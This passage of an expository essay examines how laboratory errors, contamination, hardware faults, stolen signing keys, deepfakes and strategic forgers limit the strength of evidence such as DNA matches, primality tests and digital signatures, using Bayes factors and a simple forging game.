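Suppose a laboratory reports that blood from a crime scene matches a suspect who did not leave it there. He may share the culprit's profile by coincidence, which has probability *r*. If he doesn't, a mistake or someone planting his blood may still produce the report, with probability *e*. If the laboratory was certain to report a match with whoever did leave the blood, then

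Bayes factor = 1 / [*r* + *e* × (1 − *r*)]

With *r* at one in a billion and *e* at one in a thousand, the factor is about a thousand. Better genetics would hardly help. Reducing *r* to one in a trillion would raise the factor by about one part in a million, whereas halving *e* would double it. With *r* at one in a billion, the odds that the suspect left the blood are approximately:

| Prior odds | No errors | *e* = 1 in 10,000 | *e* = 1 in 1,000 | *e* = 1 in 100 |
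|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 2 billion:1 | 20,000:1 | 2,000:1 | 200:1 |
| 1:10 | 100 million:1 | 1,000:1 | 100:1 | 10:1 |
| 1:100 | 10 million:1 | 100:1 | 10:1 | 1:1 |
| 1:1,000 | 1 million:1 | 10:1 | 1:1 | 1:10 |

Prior odds of 2:1 suit a case in which the police already have good reason to suspect the man. Odds of 1:1,000 suit a "cold hit", in which they found him by searching a database and have almost no other evidence against him. In a cold hit with an error rate of one in a thousand, the blood is as likely to be someone else's as his, even though only one person in a billion shares the profile. William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer suggests convicting only at odds of 10:1 or more. A cold hit reaches those odds only if *e* is about one in ten thousand or less.

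Laboratory errors matter less when the genetic test is weak. If *r* is one in a thousand, raising *e* from zero to one in ten thousand lowers the Bayes factor from 1,000 to about 909. If *r* is one in a billion, the same change lowers it from a billion to ten thousand.

Relatives can likewise account for most of the doubt about a DNA match. *Interpretation of DNA evidence as a paradigm for speaker recognition*, a set of lecture slides, supposes that an unrelated man has a one-in-a-million chance of sharing the suspect's profile and a brother has a one-in-a-hundred chance. If all these men were equally likely to be the culprit before the DNA evidence was considered, two brothers would add as much doubt as 20,000 unrelated men. The slides also list laboratory error and tampering among the ways a match can arise.

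False DNA matches have sent people to prison. In 1993 a jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, convicted Timothy Durham of raping an eleven-year-old girl, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had not fully separated the rapist's DNA from the girl's, and it mistook the mixture for one man's profile, which matched Durham's. Later tests cleared him, and he left prison in 1997. Repeating the original test might not have helped him, because another analyst could have misread the same mixture.

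### Measured error rates

Around 2003, experts commonly put the rate of false DNA matches between one in a hundred and one in a thousand. More recent counts are lower. *Study of CTS DNA Proficiency Tests with Regard to DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Bille, Coble and colleagues, 2022) examined tests from 2018 to 2021 in which laboratories compared samples whose origin the organisers knew. Some laboratories used software that calculates how well each person's DNA explains a mixed sample. They made no false matches in 21,600 comparisons. The others made six in 53,016, or about one in 8,800. The difference could be luck, since even at the second group's rate, the first group would have had about a 9% chance of making no false matches.

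Bille and colleagues warn against using such figures as measures of reliability. Some participants had apparently ticked the wrong box, which a reviewer would probably notice in a real case. On the other hand, laboratories usually know when they are being tested, and the samples may be easier to analyse than those from crime scenes. The totals also include comparisons between samples that did match, where a false match was impossible.

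In *Framework for Registration, Classification and Evaluation of errors*, Kloosterman (2014) reported that the Netherlands Forensic Institute carried out 472,127 DNA analyses between 2008 and 2012 and knew of 21 cases in which it had given the authorities a wrong match or a wrong exclusion. Seven were false matches, about one for every 67,000 analyses. In 13 of the 21 cases, the laboratory work was sound but someone misjudged or misreported the result. Kloosterman expected many wrong conclusions to remain undiscovered, so the true rate could be considerably higher.

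Contamination is much more common than either count suggests. Nogel (2026), in *Toward a European standard for elimination DNA databases*, describes an Austrian study that found 347 contaminations in about 46,000 crime-scene samples, or 0.75%. In Norway, researchers compared the DNA of 51 police officers with samples from about 3,545 cases and found 16 contaminations that nobody had noticed.

These rates are not *e*, for the same reason that a newspaper's misprint rate is not the φ for one winning number. An officer's DNA on a sample points to the officer, so a false match with the suspect requires the suspect's own DNA to get onto the sample. That is rarer on average, but it may be quite likely in a particular case. The Norwegian researchers found that DNA on the outside of an evidence bag can reach a clean swab during ordinary handling, so a false match is more likely for a suspect whose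 clothes travelled in the same van as the victim's than for one found through a database.

Contamination can also affect many cases at once. Police in Germany, Austria and France found the same unknown woman's DNA at more than forty crime scenes, including a murder scene, and spent years looking for the "Phantom of Heilbronn". Her DNA had got onto the swabs at the factory. Even if every laboratory had read the profile perfectly, finding it at another scene would not have been further evidence that she was a criminal.

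Proficiency tests reveal even less about deliberate misconduct, because a dishonest analyst can do the test properly. In September 2026 a judge sentenced Yvonne Woods, a former DNA analyst for the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, to ten years in prison. According to KUNC's *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data* (2026), authorities accused her of altering data to hide tampering and deleting data that showed problems with her tests. Prosecutors had to review hundreds of cases. A colleague had questioned her work as early as 2014, and the bureau temporarily took her off DNA cases in 2018, but the investigation that ended her career began only in 2023, after an intern noticed that information was missing. The case shows that manipulation can continue for years among people trained to spot it, although the accusations do not establish how many false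 matches she reported, if any.

### A test for prime numbers

Computers fail much less often than laboratories, but the same pattern appears. Many cryptographic systems rely on large prime numbers, and an adversary may try to pass off a composite number, one with smaller factors, as a prime. In each round of the Rabin–Miller test, the computer picks a random number and uses it in a calculation that a prime always passes and a composite passes at most one time in four. A composite has at most a 4⁻ᵏ chance of passing *k* rounds. For 64 rounds, that is at most 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹, which engineers consider safe.

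Gunn and colleagues add the possibility that the computer's memory fails. Looking at a simple program for testing primes, they found that the instruction for answering "composite" differs from the one for answering "prime" by a single bit. A cosmic ray that flips this bit makes the program call every odd number prime. From error rates in Google's computers, they estimate that any given bit flips with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹ per second. If the program stays in memory for a month, the probability *f* that the crucial bit has flipped is 2.6 × 10⁻¹³. The chance of accepting a composite is then

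4⁻ᵏ × (1 − *f*) + *f*

| Rounds | Chance of accepting a composite if memory never fails | Chance with the memory fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20 | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 21 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 30 | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 64 | 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ |

From the 21st round on, the fault is the more likely cause of a wrong answer. Because one flipped bit corrupts every round, the next 43 rounds reduce the risk by less than half, leaving it almost 10²⁶ times higher than the risk calculated from the mathematics alone.

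Engineers can lower this floor. A parity bit, which records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, reveals any single flip, so an undetected error requires two flips between checks. With ten checks a second, the monthly probability of such an error falls to about 2.6 × 10⁻³³. If the memory can also detect two flips, an undetected error requires three, which lowers the probability to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³. The mathematics is then the weaker step again, so more rounds would help.

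That reduction applies only to random faults. Gunn and colleagues mention work showing that a program can disturb protected memory by writing to neighbouring cells, so an attacker could flip bits deliberately, without relying on cosmic rays. The programmer may also have made a mistake, or someone may have replaced the program. If either has even a one-in-a-billion chance of having happened, the user's φ is about one in a billion, however good the memory is.

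### Digital signatures and stolen keys

A digital signature is a number that the signer calculates from a file and a secret key. Anyone can check it with a matching public key, but nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid signature without the secret key. A company called a certificate authority vouches for who owns the key. Windows uses this system to check whether a program comes from the firm named on it.

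A thief who copies the secret key can make signatures that pass every test genuine ones pass, without breaking the mathematics. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, carried valid signatures made with stolen keys. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras point out in *Certified Malware* that signed malware can get past protections that allow only signed programs to run, and that antivirus software often doesn't scan signed files. Criminals can also buy a certificate instead of stealing a key. In *Issued for Abuse*, Kozák, Gates and colleagues (2018) investigated four leading sellers on the underground market.

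Suppose a malicious program has one chance in ten thousand of carrying a certain firm's valid signature, because someone stole the signing key or fraudulently obtained a certificate. The signature's Bayes factor in favor of a program not being malicious is then at most ten thousand. A longer key would be harder to guess, but it wouldn't prevent theft. Checking a hundred files with the same signature wouldn't help either, since whoever has the key can sign them all.

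A certificate authority that learns of a theft can revoke the certificate, but this often fails too. When Kim, Kwon and colleagues presented *The Broken Shield* (2018), they said that authorities had not revoked two thirds of the compromised certificates in their earlier work. They also found that authorities sometimes entered the wrong revocation date, which left signed malware valid, and that some computers kept trusting revoked certificates because they never received the revocation information.

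### A forger who adapts

The probability of deliberate forgery depends partly on how the audience responds to the evidence. For example, thieves take more interest in a cryptographic key when more computers accept it. This does not apply to accidental errors caused by cosmic rays, which do not become more frequent when people rely on computers.

In a simple game, one claimant in 1,000 is honest and can produce a certain display, such as a signed document, at no cost. The others can forge it for $1,000. A claimant whose display the audience accepts receives $10,000. The audience accepts a display if it is more than 50% confident that the claimant is honest, rejects it if it is less than 50% confident, and is willing to do either at exactly 50%.

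The situation is stable only if the audience accepts some displays and rejects others. If it accepted every display, all the false claimants would forge one, only one display in 1,000 would be genuine, and the audience would do better to reject them all. If it rejected every display, nobody would pay to forge one, every display would be genuine, and the audience would do better to accept them all. Stability also requires that false claimants gain nothing on average from forging. This happens when the audience accepts 10% of displays, because 10% of 10,000 dollars is the 1,000 dollars a forgery costs. Finally, the audience must do equally well by accepting or rejecting a display, which is the case when half the displays are forged.

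Out of a million claimants, 1,000 are honest, and about 1,000 of the 999,000 others forge. The audience sees 2,000 displays and accepts 200, half of them false. The forgers spend a million dollars between them and get a million back. In this equilibrium φ is 1/999, just enough to bring the prior odds of 1:999 to even. The results for other values are:

| Cost of forging | Reward | Credence the audience requires | Displays accepted | False claimants who forge |
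|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 10% | 1 in 999 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 50% | 1% | 1 in 999 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 50% | 1% | 1 in 999 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 99% | 10% | About 1 in 99,000 |
| Over 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% or 99% | 100% | None |

A higher reward attracts forgers at first. If the reward rises to 100,000 dollars and the audience keeps accepting 10% of displays, a forgery that costs 1,000 dollars brings in 10,000 dollars on average, so every false claimant will want to try. The audience has to become more suspicious to deter them. There are then no more forgeries than before, but the audience rejects 99% of honest claimants instead of 90%. An audience that cannot become more suspicious, such as a computer programmed to trust every valid signature, gets more forgeries.

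Demanding more confidence helps more than one might expect. An audience that requires 99% confidence that a display is genuine still accepts 10% of displays, and only about one in a hundred of those is forged. Forgers have less reason to try when a few of them are enough to make the audience suspicious.

In this game φ falls with the prior, so there is no fixed fabrication floor, but there is a limit on how confident the audience can become. If only one claimant in a billion were honest, about one false claimant in a billion would forge, and the audience's credence in a display would still be 50%. This result assumes that forgers know how the audience behaves and care only about money. Real forgers misjudge their chances, and some people forge for amusement, so a high cost may not stop them.

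### A persuader's motive

A person's attempt to persuade an observer can also be evidence. A motive to lie weakens testimony but doesn't necessarily turn it against the claim. Laplace's witness who gained by announcing number 79 still made that number 75 times more probable than it was before he spoke. A persuader's statement counts against a claim only if he would be less likely to make the statement when the claim is true than when it is false.

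The stranger's request for five dollars may meet this condition. Suppose only one in ten thousand beings who could save a googolplex of lives would ask a passer-by for five dollars, since the rest would have no use for the money. Suppose also that one in a thousand ordinary people would ask as a trick. The request then has a Bayes factor of one tenth, so it should lower the man's confidence that the stranger has such powers.

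This does not settle whether he should pay, because his money does good only if the stranger has the powers and is making an honest offer. Hearing an offer makes an honest offer more probable, because an honest offer can't occur without an offer and the stranger might have said nothing. If the man had one chance in a thousand of hearing such a request, hearing it makes an honest offer a thousand times more probable. This is consistent with the powers having become less probable.

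The number of lives can be suspicious too, since someone who only wants money has good reason to name the largest number he can think of. But this can count against him only so much, because the probability that a swindler names a given number is at most 1. If an honest being would name it one time in a million, hearing it can reduce the odds of honesty by at most a factor of a million. That is far too little to offset a googolplex of lives, so the man being asked for money still needs a leverage penalty or some other reason to refuse.

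In some cases a motive makes an improbable claim more credible. In the musical *Guys and Dolls*, the gambler Sky Masterson recalls his father's advice never to accept a stranger's bet that the jack of spades will jump out of a sealed pack and squirt cider in your ear, because the stranger will win. The card is unlikely to do this on its own, but someone who will lose money if it doesn't has probably rigged the pack.

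### When forging becomes cheap

Until recently, a convincing film of an event that never happened required actors, sets and a lot of money. Deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or videos made with artificial intelligence, have greatly reduced the cost. In the forging game, if the cost of forging falls from $1,000 to $10, the audience accepts only 0.1% of displays instead of 10%, so it believes one of the 1,000 honest claimants instead of 100. This loss doesn't benefit the forgers, who still only break even.

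In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2021), the philosopher Don Fallis measures the information that a video carries about an event by how much it changes the probability that the event happened. Deepfakes make such a video more likely to appear when the event did not happen, so a genuine video carries less information than it used to. Suppose that a real event has an even chance of being on video, and that if it never happened, there is one chance in ten thousand of a fake. The Bayes factor is 5,000, which raises a credence of 1% to 98%. If easier forgery increases the chance of a fake to one in a hundred, the factor drops to 50 and the same genuine video raises the credence only to 34%, so even a viewer who never sees a fake loses knowledge that she would once have had.

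Low costs also make forgery worthwhile when little is at stake. In September 2025 a California judge dismissed a housing case, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake of a witness. Hardly anyone would have hired actors and a film crew for such a case. The judge's finding shows that forgeries can be detected, but the number detected is poor evidence of how many succeed. A forger with access to an automatic detector can also keep changing his video until it passes.

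Some camera makers have built digital signatures into their cameras so that anyone can check where a photograph came from. The camera is then the weakest step. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its authentication service after a user got one of its cameras to sign a picture that the camera had not taken, even though the mathematics of the signature had not failed. Even with a perfectly secure camera, someone could photograph a screen, and the signature would correctly show that the camera had taken the picture.

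### Making evidence harder to forge

The most direct way to reduce φ is to use evidence from separate channels. Many European countries keep elimination databases, which hold the DNA of police officers, laboratory staff and others who might contaminate samples. Comparing crime-scene profiles with these databases can reveal contamination even when the analyst hasn't noticed her own mistake. *Forensic DNA elimination databases in Europe* (Nogel, Pádár and Kovács, 2025) reports that the United Kingdom had identified 2,811 contaminations by April 2023 and had deleted 2,145 crime-scene profiles from its national database. The comparison can still miss contamination by people outside the database, such as the factory worker whose DNA was on the swabs, so the network of European forensic laboratories recommends adding unidentified profiles from blank control samples.

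Evidence from separate channels guards against accidents and forgery in different ways. A laboratory mistake and a faulty camera are unlikely to incriminate the same suspect. But someone who has planted blood is probably willing to alter a video too, so the chance of both forgeries may not be much lower than the chance of one. Against a forger, separate channels protect the observer by requiring more work. In the forging game, an audience that demanded ten displays, each costing 1,000 dollars to forge, would leave forgers with no profit even if it believed everyone who produced all ten. If one stolen key could produce them all, the other nine displays would add no protection.

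A good test costs honest people little and forgers a lot. A display that costs both the same may only keep out the poor. A refundable deposit can separate the two groups. Suppose the audience accepts every display, but a false claimant has a 50% chance of being exposed later and losing his deposit. If forgery brings a profit of 9,000 dollars, any deposit above 18,000 dollars makes it a losing bet, while an honest claimant gets the money back. The threat of prison has a similar purpose in a forensic laboratory, but it deters less when investigations are slow. In Colorado, nine years passed between the first complaint and the investigation. The threat deters nobody when the claim is about people in another universe, because no one will ever be able to look for them.

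Checking displays is better than rejecting most of them at random. If the audience in the game has a test that catches a little over 90% of forgeries and never fails an honest claimant, it can believe everyone who passes, and forging will no longer be worthwhile. The audience then has to keep using the test even though it hardly ever catches anyone, because forgers would return as soon as the testing stopped.

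Observers get the most protection from tests that they choose themselves and that nobody can prepare for. The Rabin–Miller test is reliable because the computer picks its numbers at random, which gives a composite at most a one in four chance of passing each round. An adversary who knew the numbers in advance could construct a composite that passes every round. Similarly, if the stranger in the alley claims to have an enormous computer, the man can multiply two very large primes that he chooses and ask for the factors. No machine on Earth could find them if the primes are large enough, but he can check the answer against his own primes. If nobody else had seen them, a correct answer would be strong evidence that the stranger has the computer, though not that the stranger is honest.
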